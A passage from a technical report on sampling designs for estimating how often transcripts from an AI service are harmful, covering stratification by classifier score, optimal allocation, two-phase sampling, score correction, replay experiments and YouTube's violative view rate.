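The fifth row is more surprising. It divides the labels according to how much of the harm each stratum contains, 80% and 20%, which seems sensible but gains nothing. This is true of any strata that all contain some harm, however good the score. If n_h = n W_h p_h/p, the variance is

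Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h = (p/n) Σ W_h(1 − p_h) = p(1 − p)/n,

exactly that of a simple random sample. When harm is rare, the standard deviation in a stratum is close to √p_h, so the best sampling rate rises with the square root of the prevalence. Flagged transcripts are 400 times as likely to be harmful as unflagged ones, but the optimal design samples them only 19 times as often.

Sampling transcripts in proportion to an accurate probability of harm has the same weakness. In *Learning to Sample*, Walenz, Sintos and colleagues (2019) used classifier scores to count database records that meet a condition that is expensive to check. They prefer stratifying on the score to sampling in proportion to it, partly because proportional sampling concentrates on records that the classifier already rates as near-certain positives. Their strata also use only the order of the scores, so a classifier that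 ranks records well but gives poor probabilities can still produce good strata.

### The miss share sets a ceiling

The miss share m is the fraction of all harmful transcripts that are in the low-score stratum, 20% in this log. It limits the gain under any allocation.

To see why, imagine that someone tells the auditor exactly how many flagged transcripts are harmful. The auditor can then spend all n labels on the unflagged stratum, which has a share W_0 of the log and a prevalence p_0. The remaining variance is

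W_0² p_0(1 − p_0)/n.

The definition of the miss share m gives W_0 p_0 = mp. Since W_0 and 1 − p_0 are both close to 1, the variance of the stratified estimate is about mp/n. The variance under simple random sampling is about p/n, so stratifying reduces the variance by a factor of about 1/m. A real auditor also has to label outputs from the flagged stratum, so cannot get a larger reduction than this.

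The next table keeps the flagged stratum at 10,000 transcripts and changes only how many of the 1,000 harmful ones are in it.

| Miss share | Flagged labels | Relative standard error | Efficiency gain | Ceiling | Harmful transcripts expected among unflagged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 892 | 24% | 1.7 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 1,616 | 17% | 3.5 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 2,942 | 10% | 10 | 20 | 0.4 |

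If f is the share of the log that the classifier flags, the gain is approximately

1/(√m + √(f(1 − m)))².

This formula does not include the prevalence p, so the gain would be about the same if harm were ten times as rare, provided the classifier still flagged 1% of the log and missed 20% of the harm. Reducing the miss share usually raises the gain more than flagging fewer harmless transcripts does. In this log, halving the miss share would raise the gain from 3.5 to about 6, while halving the flagged stratum without losing any of its 800 harmful transcripts would raise it to about 3.9.

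The last column of the table shows the drawback of a large gain. With a miss share of 5%, the auditor reads about 7,060 unflagged transcripts and has a 70% chance of finding no harmful ones. Each one the auditor finds stands for 140 harmful transcripts in the log, so it adds 14% of the true total to the estimate. The variance is still small on average, but the auditor can learn little from a single sample about whether the miss share is 5% or 20%, and the usual margin of error is unreliable.

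An auditor who trusted the classifier completely would read only flagged transcripts. If the miss share were zero, the gain would be 111. If it were 20%, the estimate would settle at 800 harmful transcripts instead of the true 1,000, no matter how many the auditor labeled.

### Rates within a topic and the share a filter caught

Auditors also estimate ratios of two unknown totals. Write R = Y/X, where Y is the total of a variable y_k and X is the total of x_k. Osier (2009), in *Variance estimation for complex indicators of poverty and inequality using linearization techniques*, derives the linearised variable of R with the quotient rule. An extra unit adds y_k to Y and x_k to X, so its influence on R is

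u_k = (X y_k − Y x_k)/X² = (y_k − R x_k)/X.

When the auditor estimates the rate of harm within one topic, x_k is 1 if the transcript is on the topic, and y_k is 1 if it is both on the topic and harmful. Every transcript on another topic then has u_k = 0, even if it is harmful. Suppose 50,000 of the million transcripts concern medication and 300 of these are harmful. A simple random sample of 10,000 from the whole log would include about three of the 300. If the log records each transcript's topic, the auditor can draw all 10,000 from the medication transcripts and expect to find 60 harmful ones, an efficiency gain of 20. The auditor can then stratify the 50,000 by harm score for a further gain.

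If only the reviewers can determine the topic, the auditor also has to estimate the topic's size. *Design-Based Inference under Deep Domain Stratification* (2026), which studies percentages in small groups of an Indian survey, warns against treating an estimated group size as fixed. The variance of the percentage has to account for the errors in the numerator and denominator and the covariance between them.

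The share of harm that a deployed filter caught has the same form, where x_k is 1 for every harmful transcript and y_k is 1 if the filter also caught it. Suppose the service uses the flag in this log as its filter, so R is 80%. Harmless transcripts have u_k = 0, whether or not the filter flagged them. A caught harmful transcript has u_k = 0.2/1,000 and a missed one has u_k = −0.8/1,000, so each missed transcript has four times the influence of a caught one.

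To estimate R, optimal allocation assigns only 460 labels to the flagged stratum, compared with 1,616 for estimating prevalence. The standard error of R is 12.6 percentage points with a simple random sample and 11.8 with optimal allocation, a gain of only 1.15. By the same argument as for the miss-share ceiling, the gain here cannot exceed about 1/R, or 1.25. This ceiling falls as R rises, so the flag is less useful for measuring what a filter misses when the filter is better.

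A second classifier that makes different mistakes would help more. Suppose it flags another 10,000 transcripts that the filter passed, and these include 150 of the 200 harmful ones that the filter missed. With these as a third stratum, the standard error falls to 7.1 points, a gain of 3.2. These figures are rough, because linearisation works best with large samples and the simple random sample contains only about ten harmful transcripts. Osier gives a similar warning about small samples and small groups.

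The same sample can be more precise than a simple random sample for one measure and less precise for another. In the 2004 European income surveys, Finland's sample of 29,070 people included a disproportionate number with high incomes. Osier estimated that the variance of the estimated poverty rate was 1.40 times what a simple random sample of the same size would give, because people with high incomes provide little information about poverty. For the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality across all incomes, the ratio was 0.78. In the terms used here, the efficiency gain was 0.71 for the poverty rate and 1.28 for the Gini coefficient.

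Comparing the rates of harm in two topics requires yet another allocation. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, consider the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. They combine labels with model predictions and choose each item's chance of being labelled to minimise the variance of the final comparison. For a group that is a share p_g of the population and has an outcome rate μ_g, their variance formula implies a sampling rate proportional to

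(typical prediction error)/(p_g μ_g(1 − μ_g)).

If two topics have the same rate of harm and equally good predictions, but one is a tenth the size of the other, the smaller topic's transcripts should be sampled at ten times the rate, so that each topic gets the same number of labels. If the goal were instead to estimate the overall prevalence, the larger topic would get ten times as many labels.

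### Choosing the cut-points

So far the classifier's flag has been fixed. If the classifier gives a score between 0 and 1, the auditor can choose the cut-off. Suppose the flag in the million-transcript log corresponds to a score of at least 0.5, and the scores and harmful transcripts are distributed as follows. Each row shows the log split into two strata, with the sample allocated optimally between them.

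| Cut-off | Transcripts above it | Harmful transcripts above it | Miss share | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 280 | 72% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 | 430 | 57% | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 3,500 | 550 | 45% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 6,000 | 680 | 32% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 800 | 20% | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 18,000 | 840 | 16% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 870 | 13% | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 50,000 | 895 | 10.5% | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 920 | 8% | 3.1 |

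The best cut-off is 0.3, and only 2.9% of the transcripts that score above it are harmful. A company that uses the score to block transcripts would probably set a much higher cut-off, to avoid blocking harmless ones. An auditor who used a blocking cut-off of 0.9 would lose most of the available gain, but would lose much less by setting the cut-off too low.

Survey statisticians usually have to choose cut-points without knowing how the outcome is distributed. The best-known method is Dalenius and Hodges's 1959 rule. The auditor sorts the scores into many narrow classes of equal width, counts the transcripts in each class (f), and adds up √f from the lowest class to the highest. The cut-points divide this cumulative total into equal parts.

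The square root comes from optimal allocation. If scores are spread evenly within a stratum, their standard deviation is proportional to the stratum's width, and the stratum's size is proportional to f times its width, so the product of the two is proportional to (√f × width)². Equal steps in the cumulative total of √f make this product about equal in every stratum, which is close to the best arrangement. Dalenius and Gurney proposed aiming for equal products directly. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with equally spaced cut-points and adjusts them until the products match. When the products are equal, optimal allocation gives every stratum the same number of labels.

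With ten classes in the example log, √f is 949 in the lowest class and adds up to 779 in the other nine. The boundary nearest to half of the total is 0.1, which gives a gain of 3.1. With five classes, the nearest boundary is 0.2 and the gain is 3.6. *A procedure for stratification by an extended Ekman rule* criticises the Dalenius–Hodges rule because its result depends on the initial number of classes, and no theory gives the best number. It adds that this arbitrariness may not matter much, because the variance is usually flat near its minimum. The example is consistent with this, since every cut-off from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a gain of at least 3.5.

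A more basic limitation for rare harm is that the rule uses only the distribution of the scores, so it gives the same cut-points for a useless classifier as for an excellent one with the same distribution. An auditor with labels from earlier audits can do better by estimating the prevalence of harm in each score range and comparing the gains directly, as in the table.

Walenz and colleagues automate this search. They label a random pilot sample, order it by score, and choose the cut-points that minimise the estimated variance under optimal allocation. By default they use four strata, with possible cut-points at every 0.05 of the score, and require about five pilot labels in each stratum. Five is far too few when harm is rare. In the example log, there is an 82% chance that a random pilot of 1,000 would include no harmful transcripts from the unflagged stratum. The estimated standard deviation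 there would then be zero, so optimal allocation would assign that stratum no labels. When they use fixed strata, Walenz and colleagues prevent this by setting a minimum number of labels per stratum, and an auditor should do the same.

The auditor should also avoid choosing cut-points to fit the labels used in the final estimate. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* warns that stratifying on the outcome itself makes the margin of error too small, and suggests stratifying on past values of the outcome instead.

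More strata help, but the benefit soon levels off. The best two-stratum design above has a gain of 3.8. Three strata, with cut-points at 0.1 and 0.5, give 4.8. Adding a fourth, with a cut-point at 0.3, gives 4.9, and using all ten score ranges gives 5.2. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) describes the same trade-off in databases, where splitting a stratum always reduces the work of sampling but adds a fixed amount of set-up work. For an auditor, the main drawback of an extra stratum is having to estimate another very small prevalence from few labels.

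### Paying for the scores

The gain of 3.5 excludes the cost of scoring. Suppose scoring a transcript costs 1% as much as labelling it, perhaps because the classifier is a large language model. Scoring the whole log then costs as much as 10,000 labels, which doubles the total cost. The same money would buy 20,000 labels for a simple random sample, so the net gain is 3.5/2, or about 1.8.

If a score costs a fraction c of a label, the net gain is

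(efficiency gain)/(1 + cN/n).

In the example, stratification stops being worthwhile when a score costs more than about 2.5% as much as a label. This limit depends on the size of the log. With 100 million transcripts and the same 10,000 labels, scores that each cost 0.01% as much as a label would double the cost of the audit. If the service already scores every transcript for another purpose, such as blocking, the auditor can use those scores at almost no extra cost.

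### Scoring only part of the log

An auditor who has to pay for scores can use two-phase sampling. In the first phase the auditor draws a large random sample of n′ transcripts and scores only those. In the second phase the auditor stratifies them by score and sends some from each stratum to reviewers. If reviewers read a fraction ν_h of the scored transcripts in stratum h, the variance is approximately

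p(1 − p)/n′ + Σ W_h σ_h²(1/ν_h − 1)/n′.

The first term is the error that would remain if reviewers read every scored transcript, and the second is the extra error from reading only some of them. Deville gives the corresponding weights, which divide by the chance of selection in each phase.

Suppose the auditor has a budget worth 20,000 labels, and scoring a transcript again costs 1% as much as labeling one. The best design scores about 220,000 transcripts, which uses as much of the budget as 2,200 labels would. The classifier flags about 2,200 of these transcripts, and reviewers label all of them, along with 15,600 of the others.

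| Design, at the same total cost | Transcripts scored | Labels | Relative standard error | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 0 | 20,000 | 22% | 1 |
| Score the whole log | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 17% | 1.8 |
| Two-phase | 220,000 | 17,800 | 13% | 3.1 |

Two-phase sampling recovers most of the gain that free scores would provide. Its one new constraint is that the only flagged transcripts available for review are those in the first sample. Here there are 2,200, fewer than the 3,000 or so that optimal allocation would call for. In the final estimate, each reviewed flagged transcript represents about 4.5 in the log, and each reviewed unflagged one about 63. The cost depends on the precision the auditor wants and hardly at all on the size of the log, so the net gain would be about the same for 100 million transcripts.

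Disease surveys use two-phase sampling when a reliable test is expensive and a screening test is cheap. The saving depends on how much more the reliable test costs. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation*, compared designs for a screening test that was right 80% of the time for both sick and healthy people. When the reliable test cost five times as much as the screening test and the prevalence was at least 10%, using only the reliable test gave a more precise estimate than two-phase sampling on the same budget.

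They also examined a cheaper alternative, which is to repeat the screening test and estimate its error rates from the disagreements, without any reliable diagnoses. This often gave smaller standard errors, but it could fail badly for rare conditions. In the worst case they simulated, the average estimate was 3.0% when the true prevalence was 0.1%. The method also assumes that a test's errors on the same person are independent, but a classifier run twice on the same transcript will usually make the same mistake. For both reasons, it is a poor substitute for human labels in an audit.

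An English study of autism among psychiatric inpatients shows how researchers choose second-phase sampling rates in practice. In *Study protocol* (2019), Tromans, Yao and colleagues planned to give 200 patients a questionnaire and then select about 25 of them for long diagnostic interviews, with higher scorers more likely to be selected.

| Questionnaire score | Chance of an interview | Patients each interview represents |
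|---|---|---|
| 19 or less | 0.1 | 10 |
| 20–24 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 25–29 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 30–39 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 40 or more | 1.0 | 1 |

Tromans and colleagues note that the design relies heavily on how well the questionnaire identifies probable cases. One autistic patient with a score of 19 or less would represent ten of the 200 patients, or 5 percentage points, equal to the entire prevalence they assumed when planning the study.

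Patients with an intellectual disability skip the questionnaire and go straight to the interviews, because no suitable questionnaire has been validated for them and autism is much more common in this group. An auditor could similarly create a separate stratum for transcripts in a language the classifier handles badly, and sample them without using the score.

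## Experiments on datasets whose labels are already known

The gains calculated for the million-transcript log depend on invented numbers for what the classifier catches and misses. Real classifiers make less regular mistakes, and a real auditor does not know how variable each stratum is. Researchers test sampling designs under these conditions by replay. They take a dataset in which people have already labelled every item, hide the labels, and reveal only those of the items the design selects. They then compare the estimate from the revealed labels with the true rate in the whole dataset, and repeat this thousands of times with new random samples.

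A design's mean squared error is the average squared difference between its estimate and the true value over repeated samples. For an unbiased estimate this equals the variance, so the ratio of two unbiased designs' mean squared errors gives the efficiency gain of one over the other. When a design fixes its strata and sample sizes in advance, researchers can calculate its variance exactly from the full set of labels. They need repeated sampling mainly for designs that adjust to the labels already collected. These experiments treat the existing labels as correct, so they measure sampling error but not reviewers' mistakes.

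### Early replays on classifier accuracy

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, estimated how often a classifier is right. They counted an item as 1 if the classifier predicted its category correctly, and used the classifier's own confidence as the proxy. Their three datasets were about 16,000 newsgroup posts, 450,000 items from a machine-learning competition, and about 700,000 news stories. They tried two to ten strata and seven ways of choosing the cut-points, and ran each design 3,000 times.

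The table gives the reduction in labels needed for an average error of 1%, compared with a simple random sample. Each figure is for one of the better choices of cut-points.

| Dataset | Proportional allocation | Equal split | Optimal allocation, estimated from a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 23% | 58% | 59% |
| Competition data | 12.5% | 16% | 23% |
| Newsgroup posts | 16% | 22% | 27% |

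For the news stories, a simple random sample needed 284 labels, proportional allocation 218, and an equal split 118. These counts imply the classifier was wrong on about 5% of the stories. If most of its errors were in a few small, low-confidence strata, an equal split would have sampled those strata heavily. An equal split is optimal only when size times standard deviation is the same in every stratum, which must have been nearly true here.

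They could not count on this elsewhere. On the competition data, an equal split gave a higher variance than simple random sampling with every method of choosing cut-points except the one that made all strata the same size. With equal-sized strata, an equal split is the same thing as proportional allocation. (The difference between 12.5% and 16% in the table is therefore due to chance or to a different number of strata.)

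Kumar and Raj also trained three classifiers on the competition data, with accuracies of 88%, 77% and 67%. Stratification reduced the variance most for the most accurate classifier. They left datasets with very unequal categories as an open problem.

### Toxic comments that a filter missed

Wei and colleagues ran an experiment closer to a harm audit. They used 1.7 million comments from news sites, each labelled by at least ten people, and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its labellers called it toxic. They then built a crude moderation filter from ten keywords. It removed 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic, but it caught only a third of the roughly 100,000 toxic comments in the dataset. Of the comments it let through, 4.1% were toxic.

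The replay estimated this 4.1% prevalence, which an auditor would need to calculate the share of toxic comments the filter caught. A simple random sample needs 2,247 labels to estimate the prevalence to within 20% of its value, and the auditor could then place the filter's catch rate between 28.9% and 37.9%.

Wei and colleagues trained three classifiers on a separate set of comments and used each to sort the unfiltered comments into eight strata. The simplest classifier scores a comment only by which words it contains. The other two, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, are language models from 2019 that also use context.

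| Classifier | Labels, usable design | Efficiency gain | Labels, cut-points and allocation chosen with all labels known | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,242 | 1.8 | 991 | 2.3 |
| DistilBERT | 961 | 2.3 | 628 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa | 940 | 2.4 | 353 | 6.4 |

The design an auditor could use has strata of equal size and sets the allocation from 50 pilot labels in each stratum. It saved 45–58% of the labels, in line with the main text of the paper, where Wei and colleagues report that the best designs save up to half the labels and the worst save none. In the appendix they write that "a few hundred" labels are enough, but that is true only of designs like those in the right-hand columns, which choose the cut-points and the allocation using hidden labels that an auditor would not have.

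The pilot uses 400 labels, more than the 353 in the last row, but it is not the main reason for the gap. The ratio between the RoBERTa designs is the same for a margin of 5%, where they need 15,025 and 5,639 labels and 400 hardly matter. Wei and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa would benefit from better cut-points. The highest of eight equal strata contains 12.5% of the comments, although only 4.1% of all comments are toxic, so it mixes the clearest cases with many harmless ones. RoBERTa saved barely more labels than DistilBERT with these strata, but needed little more than half as many labels as DistilBERT with the best cut-points and allocation.

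They also made toxicity rarer by requiring a larger share of annotators to agree, up to 95%. Stratification still saved many labels. At low prevalence, larger pilots improved the allocation, but adding strata made it worse because each stratum then had fewer pilot labels.

Wei and colleagues estimated the prevalence of personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using a classifier trained on a seventh. They labelled 400 comments from each of the six and projected savings of 15–42%. Nobody had labelled all the comments, so this was not a replay. In the community with the fewest attacks, the estimated prevalence was 1.5%, or six attacks among 400 labels, which is too few to trust the projected saving of 33%.

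### Correcting an estimate with the scores

The designs so far use scores only to decide which items people label. Score correction uses them again in the estimate. Let s̄ be the average score of the whole log, s̄_n the average score of the labelled sample, and p̂ the share of the sample that reviewers labelled harmful. The corrected estimate is

p̂ + b(s̄ − s̄_n).

If the average score is 2.0% in the sample and 1.5% in the log, the sample probably contains too many harmful transcripts. The auditor lowers the estimate by half a percentage point if b = 1 and leaves it unchanged if b = 0.

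When b = 1, the formula is also equal to the average score of the whole log plus the sample's average difference between label and score. This is the original form of prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to measure and remove a model's bias. The estimate is unbiased for any value of b that the auditor fixes in advance, however poor the scores are. The variance is smallest when

b = Cov(y, s)/Var(s),

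the slope of a regression of the labels on the scores. It is then 1 − ρ² times the variance without correction, where ρ is the correlation between labels and scores. A poor choice of b can make the variance larger than it was without the correction, so later versions estimate b from the labels.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, joined this method to stratified sampling. They correct the estimate separately in each stratum, with its own coefficient b_h, and combine the results using the stratum shares:

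Σ W_h [p̂_h + b_h(s̄_h − s̄_n,h)].

They prove that adding strata to a correction cannot increase the variance when allocation is proportional and samples are large. It reduces the variance unless the average label and the average score are both the same in every stratum. They choose the number of labels for each stratum using its size times the standard deviation of y − b_h s, the part of the label that the correction leaves unexplained. They estimate this standard deviation from the model's stated confidence.

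They tested this method on 2,727 machine-written summaries, on the answers of a question-answering system, and on 16,743 galaxies that people had classified as spiral or not. They divided each dataset into ten strata by score. On the summaries, 300 human ratings gave a margin of error about as narrow as 600 ratings would have given without scores. On the galaxies, correction alone narrowed the margin by up to about 25%, and correction with strata by up to about 35%. Matching those margins without either would take about 1.8 and 2.4 times as many labels.

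Fisch and colleagues compared their method with corrected and uncorrected estimates from simple random samples. They did not compare it with uncorrected estimates from a stratified sample, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from stratification alone.

### Separating the gains

Liu and colleagues made this comparison in October 2026 using four sources of human judgements. In three, people chose which of two AI responses they preferred: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. In the fourth, the set of answers from 19 question-answering systems described earlier, people judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer.

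For the preference data, language models from Mistral and Qwen provided the scores. They scored each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, because such models' judgements can depend on which response comes first. Together with the 19 systems, this gave 27 test cases. (Eight of them concern preferences, because Chatbot Arena provided two different quantities to estimate.)

In each of the main tests, Liu and colleagues labelled a quarter of the items. Their reference design used ten score-based strata with proportional allocation and no correction. Where a dataset had natural groups, such as types of task, they made ten strata within each group. They then changed one part of the design at a time.

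| Change in mean squared error | Preference data, 8 cases | Question answering, 19 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Adding ten score strata to a sample without them | 7–38% less | 32–66% less |
| Then adding the best linear correction | 1.0–3.5% less | 1.5–5.3% less |
| Or allocating labels by the scores' implied uncertainty | 7.1% less to 3.9% more | 49.5% less to 71.7% more |
| Or using the best possible allocation | 1.0–11.1% less | 7.8–69.3% less |

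The strata provided most of the reliable gain. To check that they helped because of the scores, Liu and colleagues shuffled the scores among the items and formed the strata again. The benefit disappeared, and average errors were within 0.2% of those without score strata.

The second row is an upper limit because it uses the best coefficient for every stratum, calculated from the hidden labels. Even so, the additional reduction was only 1.00–5.27%. The scores were informative, since correction without strata reduced the error on the preference data by 5–38%, almost the same range as strata without correction. Either method can use the information in the scores, but adding the other then reduces the error little further. Within a narrow band of scores, a sample's average score can hardly differ from the stratum's average, so there is little to correct.

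In practice the coefficients have to be estimated from the labelled sample, which can add more error than the correction removes. On the preference data, a separate coefficient for each stratum raised the error by 3–9%. A shared coefficient for each natural group kept the increase to 1% or less. More flexible, curved corrections did no better once there were ten strata.

The baseline also matters when judging more elaborate methods. Active sampling sets each item's chance of selection by how uncertain the model is about it. One such method beat a uniform sample with the same score correction for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but beat plain proportional sampling within score strata for only four.

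Ten strata per group are too many for a small sample. HelpSteer3 has four types of task, so ten strata per type make 40. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata received only two labels each. Five strata per type gave a slightly lower error.

### Strata that follow the score's mistakes

The strata in these tests were bands of the same score that the correction used. Strata based on something else may still improve a corrected estimate. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) worked out when such strata help. They studied estimates of a treatment's effect, measured on essays or other texts that people have to grade by hand, but their results also hold for the average of a single group.

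With b = 1, the estimate's sampling error depends only on the differences between labels and scores, e = y − s. Good strata therefore group items on which the model's errors are similar, whether or not their labels are. Suppose a harm classifier scores transcripts too low in one language and too high in another. Stratifying by language removes the gap in average error between the languages from the sampling error, even if harm is equally prevalent in both. The best allocation gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of e within it.

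Mozer and colleagues simulated 810 scenarios, each with 1,000 units in four strata. When the average mistake differed between strata, proportional stratification reduced the variance. When only the spread of the mistakes differed, stratifying helped little without optimal allocation, which helped most when people coded few items. When neither differed, stratifying had no benefit but did very little harm. Their optimal allocation used the true spread of the mistakes in each stratum, so its gains are the most an auditor could expect.

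This refinement matters less in the low-score stratum of a harm audit. Subtracting a score close to zero hardly changes the label, so e has almost the same spread as the label.

### Confident scores that misdirect labels

Of the four changes in the table of Liu and colleagues' results, only score-based allocation ever increased the error. For yes-or-no labels, their rule gives stratum h labels in proportion to

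W_h √(s̄_h(1 − s̄_h)),

where s̄_h is the stratum's average score. This is Neyman's rule with the average score in place of the unknown prevalence.

The rule worked best for a system whose five lowest strata contained no supported answers. Labels there provided no information, and moving most of them to other strata halved the error. In the worst case, described earlier, the top stratum's scores were almost 1, so the rule cut its sample from 25 answers to five. But people disagreed with those scores often enough that the labels had a standard deviation of 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. The cut multiplied the stratum's contribution to the variance by 6.3, and the final error was roughly that of a simple random sample, which cancelled the benefit of stratifying.

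A score can be accurate overall and still cause this problem, because allocation depends on where people's labels vary. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by making the scores more or less extreme without changing the strata. In the more extreme version, a score of 0.8 became 0.94, and the error rose in 26 of the 27 cases. In the milder version, the same score became 0.67, and the error fell in 20 cases. Milder scores usually bring the allocation closer to proportional, which limits the damage when the scores are wrong.

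In a harm audit, the equivalent danger is at the low end of the scale, where a classifier's scores may be far too close to zero. In the million-transcript log, one unflagged transcript in 5,000 is harmful. If the auditor allocated labels using scores that implied one in 50,000, the efficiency gain would fall only from 3.5 to 3.0, because the allocation rule depends on the square root of the prevalence. The gain would be 1.7 if the scores implied one in 500,000, and 0.7 if they implied one in five million, which is worse than simple random sampling. Setting a minimum number of labels for the low-score stratum prevents this loss.

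Allocation can also affect comparisons between models. Liu and colleagues used the 19 systems' estimates to pick the best one, with 100 labels per system. They picked the wrong system in 10.1% of replays with proportional allocation and 14.2% with score-based allocation. At the main budget of 250 labels, score-based allocation gave most systems a lower error than proportional allocation did, but it raised the best system's error by 51%.

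### Learning the allocation from a pilot

An auditor can label a small pilot sample to estimate how variable each stratum is, instead of trusting the scores. A larger pilot gives better estimates but leaves fewer labels to allocate. Kumar and Raj tried 5, 10 and 20 pilot labels per stratum. When the total number of labels was small, 10 worked better than 5, but 20 was much worse.

Kumar and Raj therefore proposed starting with five or ten labels per stratum and then updating the allocation after every 10 or 20 new labels. This lowered the estimated variance by a further 5–18%, and the exact settings hardly mattered. The real improvement may be smaller, because they estimated the variance from the same labels they used to set the allocation, and such estimates tend to be too low.

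Steering later labels by the pilot results can also bias the prevalence estimate. If a stratum's pilot happens to contain no harmful transcripts, the stratum looks uniform and gets few further labels, so its estimate stays close to zero. If the pilot happens to contain several, the stratum gets many more labels, which bring its estimate closer to the true rate. Estimates that start too low therefore persist more often than those that start too high, and the prevalence estimate is too low on average.

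Liu and colleagues measured the effect of this problem. They used a fifth of the labels for a pilot, then used the pilot to allocate the rest. When they pooled all the labels, the bias reached 1.8 percentage points for one of the question-answering systems, but pooling still gave a lower error than the reference design for 14 of the 19 systems. They also tried two ways of weighting the pilot labels that avoid the bias. One did better than the reference design for only one system, and the other did not do better for any.

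For all 19 systems, the allocation learned from the pilot also had a higher error than the one based only on scores, with a median increase of 9.6%. Averaging the two allocations gave a lower error than the score-based allocation for 17 systems, with a median reduction of 7.4%, but for only one of the eight preference cases. The averaged allocation's usual 95% confidence intervals also contained the true value in only 88–94% of replays.

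### Harm at one in a thousand

Most of these tests involve common outcomes. In the question-answering data, for example, people judged 71% of the best system's answers to be supported. For outcomes like these, stratifying with proportional allocation gives a large, dependable gain. Liu and colleagues sensibly recommend that design as a starting point for teams without earlier labels.

The recommendation does not apply when only 0.1% of transcripts are harmful. Nearly all of the gain then comes from labelling flagged transcripts at a higher rate, as in the million-transcript log, and this unequal allocation was the least reliable part of the design in the replays. Score correction cannot replace it. Even if the correction used all ten score ranges in that log as well as possible, its gain would be only about 1.14, because most high-scoring transcripts are harmless and the correlation between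 labels and scores is low.

A small pilot would not solve the problem either. If 0.1% of the transcripts in a log are harmful and a classifier puts all of them in the highest of eight equal strata, the prevalence there is 0.8%, and optimal allocation could achieve a gain of about 8. But a pilot with 50 labels per stratum, as Wei and colleagues use, has a 67% chance of finding no harmful transcripts. All eight strata would then look identical, so the auditor would divide the remaining labels equally and gain less than 1%.

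Finding one harmful transcript in the top stratum would help little. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative label to each pilot so that every stratum gets some labels. With 50 pilot labels per stratum, the estimated prevalence is then 1.9% in a stratum with no positives and 3.8% in a stratum with one. The top stratum would therefore get only 1.4 times as many labels as each of the others, for a gain of about 1.3. When the prevalence is this low, labels from earlier audits are a better guide to the allocation than a pilot of a few hundred labels.

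Replaying an audit at a 0.1% harm rate with 1,000 harmful transcripts would require people to label about a million transcripts, which would take about 33,000 hours at two minutes each. Researchers can imitate rare harm with less labelling by taking a dataset with many positives and deleting most of them at random. On average, this doesn't change the miss share (the share of positives the classifier misses), which largely determines the gain from optimal allocation. Wei and colleagues instead make positives rarer by requiring more annotators to agree that a comment is toxic. This probably lowers the miss share, because the comments still labelled toxic are the most obvious ones. Neither method imitates users who disguise harmful requests to get past a classifier, which would raise the miss share.

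## Measurement systems in use on platforms and AI services

A replay at a prevalence of 0.1% would take about a million labels. YouTube's reviewers produce nearly 1.5 million labels a year to estimate the share of views that go to videos breaking the site's rules, usually one or two in a thousand. Nobody knows the true rate on a live platform, so these estimates can't be checked against it as they can in a replay. But the published descriptions of such systems contain enough numbers to calculate how many labels a simple random sample would have needed. AI services have published much less about how they measure harm.

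### YouTube's five strata

YouTube has tracked its violative view rate since 2017, and its *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes the rate as the company's primary measure of its responsibility work. The unit is a view, so a violating video with a million views counts a million times. The most detailed public account of the design is by Barnett, whom Google paid for the assessment. Barnett read internal documents and interviewed staff, but had no access to the data or the code and did not evaluate the classifier or the reviewers.

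The classifier gives each video a score from 0 to 1. YouTube sorts the scored videos into four strata by risk and puts videos without a score, such as those uploaded very shortly before the sampling, into a fifth. Every day the system draws random views from each stratum, and trained reviewers judge the videos. YouTube then combines the five strata's rates, weighting each by the stratum's share of views. The quarterly figure is the average of the daily estimates, weighted by the number of views each day.

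Barnett tested whether five strata are enough on a made-up population similar to YouTube's, with a violation rate of 0.2% and 4,000 items labeled a day. The first two columns of figures and the optimal sample sizes below are Barnett's, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Stratum | Share of views | Violation rate | Share of all violations | Labels, proportional | Labels, optimal | Violations expected, optimal |
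|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 20% | 3,200 | 2,098 | 1.0 |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 25% | 400 | 828 | 4.1 |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 25% | 200 | 584 | 5.8 |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 25% | 40 | 256 | 12.8 |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5% | 160 | 234 | 0.6 |
| Total | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 24.4 |

With optimal allocation, the standard deviation of a day's estimate is 0.054 percentage points. It would be 0.071 points with a simple random sample of 4,000 views, so the variance is lower by a factor of 1.7. Proportional allocation over the same strata would improve efficiency by only 1.5%. As in the million-transcript log, nearly all of the benefit comes from labelling risky strata at a higher rate.

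A gain of 1.7 is only half the 3.5 calculated for that log, and the reason is the classifier. When harm is rare, the gain from optimal allocation over any number of strata is approximately

1/(√(W_1 a_1) + √(W_2 a_2) + …)²,

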